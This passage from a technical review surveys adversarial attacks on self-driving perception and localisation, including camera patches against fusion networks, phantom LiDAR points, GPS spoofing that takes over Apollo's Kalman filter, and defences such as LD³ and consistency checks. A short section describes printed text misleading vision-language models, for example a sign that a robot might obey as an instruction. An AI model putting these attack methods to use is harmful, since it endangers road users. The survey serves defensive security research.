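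Some fusion systems also get less diversity from having several sensors than one might expect. The team designed panels for six systems that merge sensor data before the final detection. In KITTI scenes, again with simulated radar data, all six detected every target car without the panels. The table shows how often they detected the cars with the panels, and which sensor most influenced the final answer.

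| System | Sensors | Cars detected under attack | Most influential sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Camera, LiDAR | 8% | LiDAR, 81% |
| CRFNet | Camera, radar | 4% | Camera, 77% |
| RadarNet | LiDAR, radar | 2% | LiDAR, 90% |
| LFusion | Camera, radar | 0% | Radar, 69% |
| RRPN | Camera, radar | 0% | Radar, 99% |
| HD-FPNet | All three | 10% | Camera, 72% |

In a late-fusion system, the sensors' influence was much more even, at 37% for LiDAR, 35% for the camera and 28% for radar. These shares are approximate because the team estimated the LiDAR's influence by moving the panels, which also has a large effect on the other two sensors. Still, RRPN is close to a radar-only system with a camera attached, so a designer who counted it as two independent sensors would overestimate its protection.

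Using 2*f* + 1 sensors to withstand *f* compromised ones doesn't protect against these attacks either, because in both, one kind of object compromised every sensor in the system. A designer therefore can't determine how large *f* should be from a list of modalities.

Using different modalities still helps in darkness and fog. An extra modality can also defeat an attack designed without it, as the radar did with the roof object. If the attacker knows about the extra modality, it at least makes the attack harder to design, because the attack has to fool every sensor at once.

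There is still little evidence on attacks against several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues found only 6 attacks at the fusion stage in the 48 studies they reviewed, and note that papers often recommend fusion as a defence without testing it against the attack they describe. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers attacks on five fusion systems, but only on one modality at a time.

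Adding a sensor with a different viewpoint may help more than adding another type of sensor in the same place. Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, placing cameras and LiDARs far apart with overlapping views, so that one shape would have to work from very different angles. Small differences in viewpoint are unlikely to be enough. Zhu's panels, which were designed for a range of approaches, worked almost equally well whether the test car approached from directly behind the target or from slightly to either side. An extra sensor would therefore need a view from well outside that range.

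## Attacks on a single sensor of a fused system

Zhu and colleagues' panels had to fool camera, LiDAR and radar together, because a system that keeps a separate list of objects for each sensor can still act on one correct list. Many newer systems instead merge the sensors' features inside a single neural network, and an attacker may need to fool only one sensor to fool the whole system.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested networks with three inputs by attacking one input at a time and leaving the other two correct. One network recognised actions in kitchen videos from the picture, the motion between frames and the sound. It chose the right verb 59.0% of the time on unaltered videos, but 0.2% of the time or less when any one input was attacked. Another network detected cars from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map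 and a depth map computed from a stereo camera. Its score fell from 93.5 out of 100 to between 1.6 and 14.3, depending on which input was attacked.

Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, one for each input, worked no better. One extreme value can dominate an average, as with distance readings.

### Why two correct inputs can lose to one false one

The weakness comes from how these networks are trained. Training rewards accuracy on recordings in which every sensor works, so the inputs almost always agree, and the network can rely heavily on whichever input predicts the answer most easily. The recordings include no cases where that input is false and the others are right, so the network doesn't learn to reduce that input's influence when they conflict.

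Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, show how the damage spreads with a tiny network that has two image features, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and three LiDAR features. Each fused feature *c*ᵢ is a weighted sum of all five. If an attack on the camera changes *a*₁ by Δ, the fused feature becomes

*c*ᵢ′ = *c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ₁ · Δ

where *w*ᵢ₁ is the weight that *c*ᵢ gives to *a*₁. The LiDAR features are as correct as before, but every fused feature that uses *a*₁ is now wrong.

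Giving a sensor a small weight provides only limited protection against attacks on it. Suppose a fused feature is 0.1 times an image feature plus 0.9 times a LiDAR feature, and both normally equal 1, so the sum is 1. An attack that raises the image feature to 21 raises the sum to 3. Later layers receive only the sum, which could have risen because of either sensor.

### Camera patches against camera-LiDAR networks

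Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR networks through the camera alone, although the camera is the less important of the two sensors. They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and accurately a network detects several kinds of object. On a standard test, one of the six, BEVFusion-PKU, scores 0.227 when trained with cameras alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both. Random noise also harmed fused networks less when it was in the camera images than when it was in the LiDAR data.

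The team first mapped which parts of the camera image an attack could exploit. In four of the networks, the vulnerable parts were mainly the objects. The two BEVFusion networks, developed separately under the same name, were sensitive across the whole scene, including empty road.

They then designed two white-box patches for each network and inserted them digitally into recorded camera images. One simulated a 2 by 2.5 metre print lying on the road 7 metres ahead of the car, and the other a one-metre-square print covering part of the back of the vehicle in front. The table gives the detection score for all objects in the scene with the road patch, and the network's confidence score for the vehicle ahead with the vehicle patch.

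| Network | All objects, no patch | All objects, road patch | Vehicle ahead, no patch | Vehicle ahead, patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |

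The road patch affected only the two networks that were sensitive to the whole scene. BEVFusion-PKU's score for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, even though the patch touched none of them. The patch on the vehicle worked against all six networks, cutting their average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the team's 0.3 threshold for counting a detection. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

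Fusion provided some protection. A camera-only network lost 90% of its confidence in the patched vehicle, while the fused networks lost 79% on average. But a LiDAR would barely detect a flat print on the road, so the camera made the road attack on BEVFusion-PKU possible, though it had also raised the network's score on ordinary data by 0.03.

The difference between the networks seems to come from how they extract image features. Both BEVFusion networks use a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, so a patch on the road can affect the features of a pedestrian several metres away. Most of the others use a convolutional network, whose layers combine small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. The team recommends using convolutional networks for this reason, but they would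 not stop a patch on the object itself.

The road attack has a short range. In a separate test with a larger patch, it reduced BEVFusion-PKU's score by 59% from 9 metres away but by only 0.3% from 10 metres. The attack therefore threatens a car pulling away from a junction more than one approaching at speed. All the frames in the test came from one scene in which the car was waiting at a traffic light; the first half were used to design the patch and the second half to test it. The patch on a vehicle worked from farther away. In simulation, the metre-square version cut DeepInteraction's confidence from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 metres, but a half-metre version had almost no effect at that distance.

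For a physical test, the team printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it. They matched the people's positions to those of the pedestrians in an existing recording, then replaced the recording's front-camera images with the photographs and kept its LiDAR data. Average confidence fell from 0.672 without the patch to 0.217 with it. The printed patch therefore works when photographed with a real camera, but no vehicle recorded it with both sensors. Apollo and Autoware also use late fusion, so a camera attack on them would not corrupt the LiDAR's own results.

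### False laser points that agree with the camera

An attacker can also leave the camera alone and add false points to the LiDAR's point cloud. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that fusion protects well against a simple version of this attack, in which the attacker adds a phantom car without considering what the camera can see. In simulation, this generally fooled three of four fusion networks less than 5% of the time. The fourth was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

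The protection failed when attackers chose false points that fit the camera image. A single camera's image of a car is consistent with an object at any distance along the same line of sight. Hallyburton and colleagues placed the false points on that line, in front of a real car or behind it, so the phantom object appeared to match the camera image.

The attacker needed to know roughly where the real car was but nothing about the perception software. In one example, the attacker placed 20 false points 7 metres behind a real car, and the fusion network reported the car at the false position despite the 238 genuine points on the car.

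In more than 75 million simulated attacks, the method worked against all seven networks tested, four of which combined camera and LiDAR. An eighth system, Apollo, was also vulnerable. The attacker could use nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away to create a phantom. At 35 metres, the attack could also hide about half of the real cars from all but one of the networks. A car counts as vulnerable in these figures if any tested number and position of false points worked, so an attacker with one attempt would succeed less often.

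The team also showed with real equipment that they could move a cluster of false points closer to a LiDAR or farther away, in line with a car. They did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the attacker and the target car moving.

A stereo camera could expose some of these false distances. With the earlier example camera, moving a car from 25 to 32 metres changes its disparity by 3 pixels, which is easy to detect. Moving it from 100 to 107 metres changes the disparity by only 0.2 pixels, so the check would be much weaker at long range.

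Hallyburton and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit a rule for discarding suspicious detections to remove genuine ones. The defence CARLO deletes a detected object if many laser points seem to have passed through it, because a solid car would have blocked them. By adding false points behind a real car, an attacker could make CARLO delete the car. This worked in more than 40% of attempts at 50 metres.

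In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who knows the network and can optimise the false LiDAR points. They placed the points above a car's roof, at positions the LiDAR could have measured, and left the images unchanged. In a simulation with 100 cars, 20 points hid 39% of the cars and 200 points hid 99%. More distant cars were easier to hide because they returned fewer genuine points. The researchers tested only one older fusion network, MVX-Net, and did not inject the points into a real LiDAR.

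### Blurred cameras and corrupted radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* compares attacks on the camera with attacks on the radar in five networks. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth. The team used black-box attacks to alter one sensor's data at a time in recordings from nuScenes, a dataset of real drives.

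Three of the eight camera attacks were ordinary blurs, of the kind dirt on a lens might cause. Four more imitated motion blur, which earlier researchers had produced by using sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. The last imitated an extra lens that makes part of the image larger or smaller. The three radar attacks gave points false distances, removed points or added false ones.

The table shows results for the strongest of each attack's three settings. For RADIANT and CRN, the figures are changes in mean average precision, so a fall is bad. For the other three, they are changes in average depth error, so a rise is bad. All percentages are calculated from the study's scores.

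| Attack | RADIANT | CRN | RC-PDA | Cam&mmWave | DORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | −25% | −25% | +130% | +417% | +96% |
| Camera: median blur | −25% | −25% | +192% | +398% | +112% |
| Camera: bilateral blur | −21% | −21% | +139% | +185% | +75% |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | −25% | −25% | +175% | +412% | +333% |
| Camera: horizontal motion blur | −25% | −25% | +129% | +347% | +125% |
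| Camera: radial blur | −25% | −25% | +243% | +384% | +154% |
| Camera: rotational blur | −25% | −24% | +191% | +343% | +353% |
| Camera: extra lens | −26% | −23% | +111% | +280% | +76% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −4% | −8% | +21% | +13% | +17% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | −3% | −3% | +4% | +3% | +2% |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | −2% | −7% | +2% | +2% | +1% |

(The study lists two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the one with the smaller error on unaltered images. The networks' scores without an attack also differ between some of the camera and radar tests, so each percentage compares an attack with the unaltered result from its own test.)

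The study reports that even the mildest vertical motion blur raised depth error by 251% for Cam&mmWave, 104% for DORN and 48% for RC-PDA.

The two object detectors lost about a quarter of their score under almost every strong camera attack, however different the attacks were. One possible reason is that the attacks altered images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes vehicles. If so, detection straight ahead may have suffered far more than the overall score did.

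The networks depend mainly on the camera because its image is dense and detailed, while radar supplies relatively few points. The object detectors commonly use the image to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Some networks also give less weight to radar points with low confidence. These steps limit the harm from false radar points, but they may also discard correct points that contradict a false image, so that radar can do little to correct the camera.

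This imbalance results from design choices and can go the other way. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that the camera-radar network RRPN depends almost entirely on radar.

The study is stronger evidence about faults and crude interference than about skilled attackers. Blurring an image removes information, whereas a skilled attacker can add a patch optimised to mislead a particular network. The radar changes were not optimised either, so a better radar attack might do more damage than these figures suggest. There is also no common scale for comparing a given amount of blur with the loss of 70% of the radar points.

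The study proposes that future systems continuously estimate each sensor's reliability and give less weight to a doubtful one. When camera and radar disagree, a prediction from earlier frames could serve as a third reading to help identify which is wrong. The team did not build or test this system.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

If a network fails because its training data contained no false inputs, one remedy is to add some. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, proposed a training penalty that balances the damage caused by corrupting different inputs, and a simple layer for combining the inputs. They reported robustness and high accuracy, but their main tests used random corruption, and they left a fuller study of deliberate attacks to later work.

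Yang, Lin and colleagues took up that problem. They added a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the features from all the inputs. For three inputs it returns four probabilities, one that each input is false and one that all are sound. The main network also prepares four fused versions of the features. Three of these each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses them all. The final result is their average, weighted by the four probabilities:

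*z* = Σᵢ *o*ᵢ · *e*ᵢ

where *e*ᵢ is a fused version and *o*ᵢ is the probability that it is the right one to use. If the odd-one-out network is 90% sure that the camera is false, the version without the camera gets 90% of the weight. The other three still include the camera, so a false image keeps some influence unless the probability is close to 100%.

During training, the team attacked each input in turn and taught the odd-one-out network to identify the attacked one. They left each sensor's feature extractor unchanged, so only about 3% of the car detector's parameters needed training on attacked data, which saved a lot of computation.

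The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI, on a scale of 0 to 100. The attacker knew how the defence worked and could change each input value by up to about 6% of its range.

| Method | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Kim and Ghosh's method, adapted | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned weights for each input | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
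| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Network without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defence improved performance greatly, coming within about 5 points of a network built without the attacked input, which is like knowing in advance which sensor to ignore. Kim and Ghosh's method did badly, but Yang, Lin and colleagues had adapted it to a different network and a different kind of test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original handles random faults.

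According to the paper's summary, the defence does not reduce performance on unaltered data, but the detailed results for KITTI show a small loss. Scores were 3.0 points lower for cars, 1.6 for pedestrians and 2.3 for cyclists than with the better of two ordinary fusion methods. Performance did not fall on the kitchen videos, and accuracy for verbs rose from 59.0% to 61.5%.

The method works better when the inputs overlap more. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time. On kitchen videos, where sound and picture often carry different information, it did so 73% to 89% of the time. It also wrongly flagged an input in about a third of unaltered videos. Leaving out an input also reduces performance more on the kitchen videos than on KITTI. Without the picture, a network recognised the complete action 21.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for ordinary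 fusion of all three unaltered inputs. When the picture was attacked, the defended network recognised the complete action 16.8% of the time.

The driving test may also make the sensors look more independent than they are. The stereo depth map is computed from camera images, but the attack changed the camera image and left the depth map untouched. An intruder in the car's computer might be able to do that, but a pattern in the street would affect both inputs. If it fooled both, only the LiDAR would be correct, and the defence would probably reject it because it disagreed with the other two.

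The team tested the defence against adaptive attacks, so the evidence for it is better than for many defences. But the attacks ran for only ten steps, and longer attacks can find weaknesses that short ones miss, as happened with Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The attacks were also all digital and targeted one input at a time. The method needs at least three inputs, because with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Many driving networks combine only a camera and a LiDAR.

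### Written words as a false input

Some robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together, to interpret their surroundings and decide what to do. An attacker can also mislead such a model with written words in the scene. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a handwritten "iPod" note to an apple, and their image-recognition model CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, even though the fruit was still in plain view. If a robot receives its tasks as text, its model may also treat a printed sign as an instruction. Adding a LiDAR would not help much, because it would correctly measure the sign's position but provide no evidence about whether to obey it.

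## Position estimates: when the filter rejects the honest sensor

The attacks so far made vehicles misread their surroundings. A self-driving car also has to know its own position on the road to within centimetres. Common designs use the position estimate, not the obstacle-detection software, to check whether the car is still in its lane. A car with a false position can therefore drive off the road even if it detects every object correctly.

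A vehicle usually gets its position from three kinds of sensor. A satellite-navigation (GPS) receiver works almost anywhere outdoors, but buildings reflect the signals and distort its readings. A LiDAR program matches laser scans to a stored map, which is very accurate unless the weather is bad or the map is out of date. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second, but their errors add up. As Khan and colleagues note, vehicles often combine these readings with a Kalman filter. Most such filters already discard any reading that disagrees too much with their position estimate.

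### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The filter stores an estimate *x* and a variance *P*, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. It repeats two steps:

prediction: *x*⁻ = *x* + *u*, *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*

update: *x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *x*⁻), *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻, where *K* = *P*⁻/(*P*⁻ + *R*)

Here *u* is the movement the motion sensors measured since the last estimate, and *Q* is the uncertainty this adds. A new position reading *z* has variance *R*. The filter corrects its predicted position by a share *K*, called the gain, of the difference between *z* and that prediction.

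Suppose the filter puts a car 2.00 metres from the kerb, with a variance of 0.03. The motion sensors indicate that the car has moved 0.10 metres away from the kerb and add 0.01 to the variance. The prediction is therefore 2.10 metres with a variance of 0.04. A satellite reading of 2.30 metres then arrives, with a variance of 0.12. The gain is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, so the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 2.15 metres, and the variance falls back to 0.03. (This is the inverse-variance weighting that people roughly follow when they combine sight and touch.)

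The rule for ignoring a reading is called gating. The filter rejects a reading if

(*z* − *x*⁻)² / (*P*⁻ + *R*) > 3.841

A correct reading with normally distributed errors scores above the threshold of 1.96 squared 5% of the time. In the example, the gate extends 0.78 metres to either side of the prediction. A reading of 3.10 metres scores 1/0.16 = 6.25, so the filter rejects it.

### How a gradual error shuts out the correct sensor

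Suppose a car stays at the centre of its lane, at position 0, and the LiDAR correctly reads 0 every time. The satellite reading is false and drifts sideways by 0.2 metres at each step. Its stated variance is 0.04, while the LiDAR's is 0.18 because rain has made the map match less certain.

If the prediction also has a variance of 0.04, the satellite reading gets a gain of 0.5 and the LiDAR reading that follows gets a gain of 0.1. The gates are 0.55 metres for the satellite and 0.88 metres for the LiDAR. The motion sensors report no sideways movement and add 0.022 to the variance between steps, so the gains and gates stay constant until the filter rejects a reading.

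| Step | Satellite reading | Estimate after satellite | LiDAR reading of 0 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m | 0.10 m | accepted | 0.09 m |
| 2 | 0.40 m | 0.25 m | accepted | 0.22 m |
| 3 | 0.60 m | 0.41 m | accepted | 0.37 m |
| 4 | 0.80 m | 0.58 m | accepted | 0.53 m |
| 5 | 1.00 m | 0.76 m | accepted | 0.69 m |
| 6 | 1.20 m | 0.94 m | rejected | 0.94 m |
| 7 | 1.40 m | 1.18 m | rejected | 1.18 m |
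| 8 | 1.60 m | 1.40 m | rejected | 1.40 m |

At step 6 the estimate is 0.94 metres from the true position, so the correct reading falls outside the LiDAR's gate. From then on nothing corrects the estimate. The satellite readings are never more than 0.51 metres from the prediction, so the filter accepts them all. If the reading of 1.20 metres had arrived at the first step, the filter would have rejected it.

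The result depends on which sensor leaves its gate first. If the LiDAR's variance is 0.02 instead of 0.18, its gain is about one half, which keeps the estimate close to 0. The fourth satellite reading is then 0.63 metres from the prediction, outside a gate of 0.52, so the filter rejects the false sensor.

The same rule therefore protects the car in one case and disables its only correct position sensor in the other. The rule is only as reliable as the filter's prediction, which it compares readings against, and here the false readings have helped produce that prediction. A majority vote would not help either, because only two sensors measure position directly.

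### The test on Baidu Apollo

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, investigated whether this happens in Baidu Apollo's filter, which was built for real cars. Its average error was 5.4 centimetres in Baidu's own road tests. The attacker could falsify only the satellite position. This threat is realistic because civilian GPS signals carried no proof of origin. The paper cites an investigation that found 9,883 such incidents affecting 1,311 civilian ships' systems in Russia since 2016. Newer schemes authenticate satellite signals, but Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, report that most self-driving vehicles have receivers too old to use them.

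The team first searched for the most damaging false readings in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, fusion kept the shift in the estimate below 0.9 metres, the amount needed to leave a narrow local road, even with the worst readings. On artificial data without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 7.6 centimetres.

In 14% of the stretches, however, the shift exceeded 2 metres. The error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. It was strongly associated with a large initial uncertainty in the filter's estimate and a large stated uncertainty in the LiDAR position. Both result from ordinary noise and imperfect map matching, so an attacker can't create them at will. In the team's attack, FusionRipper, the attacker instead waits for a vulnerable period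 and then exploits it.

The FusionRipper tests used six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a public dataset. The table gives success rates for attacks lasting up to two minutes, except in the second row, where the limit is 90 seconds.

| Test | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack settings for each drive, lowest result | 97% | 91% |
| Settings chosen on other drives, average | 84% | 81% |
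| Random false positions, Apollo drive only | 4% | 0.2% |

The headline figures, in the first row, apply only to an attacker who has the best settings for that particular drive. The second row is a fairer guide to what an attacker could expect. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

The public dataset had no suitable LiDAR map, so for those five drives the team gave the filter the true position as its LiDAR reading, with a typical stated uncertainty. The attack still succeeded, even though one of the filter's two position sources was exactly right.

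The team tested the attack on recordings and in a simulator, not on a real vehicle, because of the cost and the legal limits on transmitting false signals. For the recordings, they assumed that an error in the position estimate would move the car an equal distance in the opposite direction, because a car whose estimate is too far right steers left. When they added Apollo's steering calculations to one recording, the success rates were 97% and 94%. In the simulator, they ran the complete Apollo system, and the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

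It is also unclear how far the result applies to other companies' cars, because Apollo's was the only filter of this quality that the researchers could obtain. The researchers informed 29 companies, of which 17 began investigating and one was working on a fix, according to Synced (2021).

The 2020 analysis found no significant link between motion-sensor readings and take-over. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), having found that a filter is easier to take over during acceleration and fast cruising. Timing their attack for those moments raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82% for making the vehicle leave the road, and from 45.5% to 73.5% for making it enter the opposite lane. They also report tests on real vehicles. The starting rates are well below those from 2020, so the success rate evidently depends a good deal on the test.

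### Checking the position against the lane markings

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, used a reference from outside the filter. Their defence, LD³, calculates the car's distance from the lane centre in two ways: from the filter's position on a map, and from the lane lines in the camera image. It then accumulates the disagreement *r* between the two:

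*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*r*ᵢ| − *b*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. With the chosen settings, *b* is 0.6 metres and the threshold is 0.1. A steady disagreement of 0.5 metres never triggers the alarm, while one of 0.65 metres triggers it at the third check, within a fraction of a second.

LD³ detected all 562 attacks on recordings from four drives, with no false alarms. On average, it detected them before the position error reached 0.5 metres. The team chose the alarm settings using the same recordings, so the perfect score somewhat overstates its accuracy. But LD³ also correctly classified all 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches of a separate night drive, where the team simulated the attacks by adding the position errors from an earlier one.

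An older method, SAVIOR, predicts a vehicle's movement from its control commands and compares that prediction with the sensor readings. It works well on drones but did little better than guessing here. On one drive, the kind of motion model it uses was off by an average of 1.08 metres within a second. That is more than the error needed to push a car off a narrow road, so a reference this imprecise is of little use for detecting such an attack.

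After detecting an attack, the car still has to stop safely without a reliable position. When the car braked but kept steering by the filter, more than 75% of attacks on one motorway drive still pushed it as far as the attacker wanted. LD³ therefore combines the filter's position with the camera's while braking, and gives less weight to whichever puts the car farther from the lane centre. This way, every car stopped within its lane, although four on motorways briefly crossed a line first.

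However, the rule gives more weight to a false source that places the car at the lane centre than to a correct one that places it off-centre. LD³ limits the harm by stopping the car quickly.

The team also tested LD³ on a full-size experimental vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. With LD³, the vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre on average. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than 2 metres before someone stopped it by remote control. The team inserted the false positions in software and took the lane-line positions from the map instead of a camera. The test is therefore good evidence that the stopping method works, but not that the camera check would work on the road.

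### Attackers who know about the lane check

Shen, Luo and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the alarm settings and keeps the error just small enough to avoid triggering the alarm. They calculated that this error could reach at most 0.7 metres, about enough to touch a lane line. If the attacker could also time the attack for a rare large error in lane detection, the limit rose to between 1.06 and 1.29 metres, depending on the drive. They consider this acceptable because they assume the attacker needs 1.3 metres on local roads. But in the 2020 study, the distance needed to leave a narrow local road was 0.9 metres, so the undetected error from a well-timed attack could be enough on such a road.

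Attacking the lane detector alone achieved little. When the team simulated the effect of a printed road patch designed to mislead it, the car moved an average of at most 8 centimetres off-centre while stopping. Attacking the filter and the lane detector together might defeat the check, but the team did not test this. They argue that such an attack would be hard to coordinate, because an attacker can't predict where the filter will be weak and so wouldn't know where to put the patch.

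LD³ also can't work where there are no lane lines, as at many junctions, though only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts in the recordings reached their goal in such places. It responds to an alarm by stopping the car in its lane, which may itself be dangerous on a motorway. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could trigger the alarm.

### Later defences

Aldeen and colleagues compare manoeuvres instead of exact positions. Their vision-language model describes what the car is doing, such as turning right, based on camera images, speed, acceleration and rate of turn. The system raises an alarm if the satellite track implies a different manoeuvre. On recordings from public roads in Alabama, with simulated attacks added, the model scored 94% to 95% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. It caught every false turn and every false movement of a stationary car, and 88% to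 93% of cases in which the reported position froze while the car kept moving. But they largely exclude gradual drift like FusionRipper's, because a car drifting half a metre sideways still appears to be driving straight.

Other researchers try to recover the correct position so that the car can continue. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) check satellite positions against camera and map data, then use another kind of Kalman filter to estimate the position after an alarm. They tested this in a simulator and on public recordings. *GPS Attack Detection and Defense for Secure Localization* describes a method that uses information from neighbouring vehicles and was tested in simulations based on three sets of real driving data.

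Shen, Won and colleagues warned in 2020 that correcting a position means combining sensors again, which can bring back the take-over problem. Information from neighbouring vehicles may not be independent either, because a false satellite signal strong enough to mislead one car may also reach the cars around it.

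## Checking inputs against each other, and proofs of robustness

LD³ detects a false satellite position because the position no longer matches the lane lines in the camera image. The same approach can work wherever two things should agree. Engineers call a relation that holds in every real scene an invariant, and a consistency check raises an alarm when the data violate it. Researchers have built four main kinds of consistency check.

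| What the check compares | What should hold | What an attacker must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Different sensors | Camera and LiDAR report an object in the same place | Hide or invent the object for both, or put false laser points in line with a real one |
| Overlapping cameras | Two cameras show the same thing where their views overlap | Change the scene itself, or change both images to match |
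| Moments in time | An object keeps its identity and moves as a real one would | Keep up the deception from frame to frame, with plausible motion |
| Tasks on one image | Two networks find the same objects | Fool both networks in the same way |

A late-fusion system already does a simple check between sensors by looking for a camera box that overlaps the LiDAR's box. Hallyburton's phantom cars passed this check because they lay on the camera's line of sight to a real car. Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that coordinates an infrared laser with false LiDAR points, and report that it can create phantom objects that the fusion step accepts with high confidence. They also list defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap.

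### Overlapping cameras and successive frames

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) combined a check between cameras with a check over time. The work used the CARLA simulator and two networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, that turn sensor data directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. One attack blurred the camera images in the way sound can. Another added faint patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there, and a third imitated electromagnetic interference, which leaves coloured strips across the picture. The other sensors' readings stayed correct.

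The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. (All runs used one route of 1.1 km, and the scores are noisy. Some attacks even raised Interfuser's.)

The detector takes images from left, centre and right cameras at two moments 0.05 seconds apart. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One layer then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. The detector uses the result to label the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 normal ones. The best rival method was right 98.1% of the time.

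The detector had trained on labelled examples of the same three attacks, so the perfect score is poor evidence that AD² would notice a fourth kind. Sahu and colleagues also tried to find attacked images by looking for unusual ones, without showing the method any attacks. Only the blurred images stood out, and only partly, while the other two kinds were mixed in with normal images.

They did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which would be hard to produce amid background noise. That is plausible for two of the attacks, but the ghost-object attack changes pixel values digitally, so the argument doesn't cover it.

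### Checking how things move

Checks for consistency over time have a longer history. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents 3D-TC2, which uses objects' earlier motion to predict where they should be in a LiDAR scan, then compares the prediction with the detector's output. The prototype detected fake cars with a reported success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%. This kind of check catches fake objects that appear suddenly or move erratically, but it might miss one that moves like a real car.

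Earlier, in 2020, other researchers studied a different kind of "phantom", an image projected onto a road or wall. Their detector combined several cues to distinguish projected images from real objects.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's label fits its motion. A tracker draws a box around the object in each frame, and how the box's position and size change depends on what the object is. If the label is "person" but the box moves like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. In real-world experiments with patches shown on a display or projected, it detected 96% of attacks on average.

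Results from outside the team are weaker. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a test on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians to the detection network. PercepGuard's F1 score was 78%.

An adaptive attack did far more damage. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on systems that use a camera to follow a chosen target, and one version produces false boxes that also satisfy PercepGuard's check. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks, compared with the 99% originally reported. Its original false-alarm rate was about 5%, so the attack was less likely to set off an alarm than ordinary traffic. The task differs somewhat from the one PercepGuard was built for, which may explain part of the drop, but hardly all of it.

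An attacker can also avoid disturbing the relation that a defense checks. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly shifts the detected boxes around vehicles, so that the car mispredicts their future paths. The labels stay correct and the motion stays believable. PercepGuard, which checks labels against motion, flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

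A later system, VOGUES, looks for attacks that hijack the tracker itself, using checks such as whether a tracked person's body pose stays consistent. The evidence on adaptive attacks is more encouraging here. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that they needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on tracking attacks, which makes them harder to carry out but doesn't rule them out.

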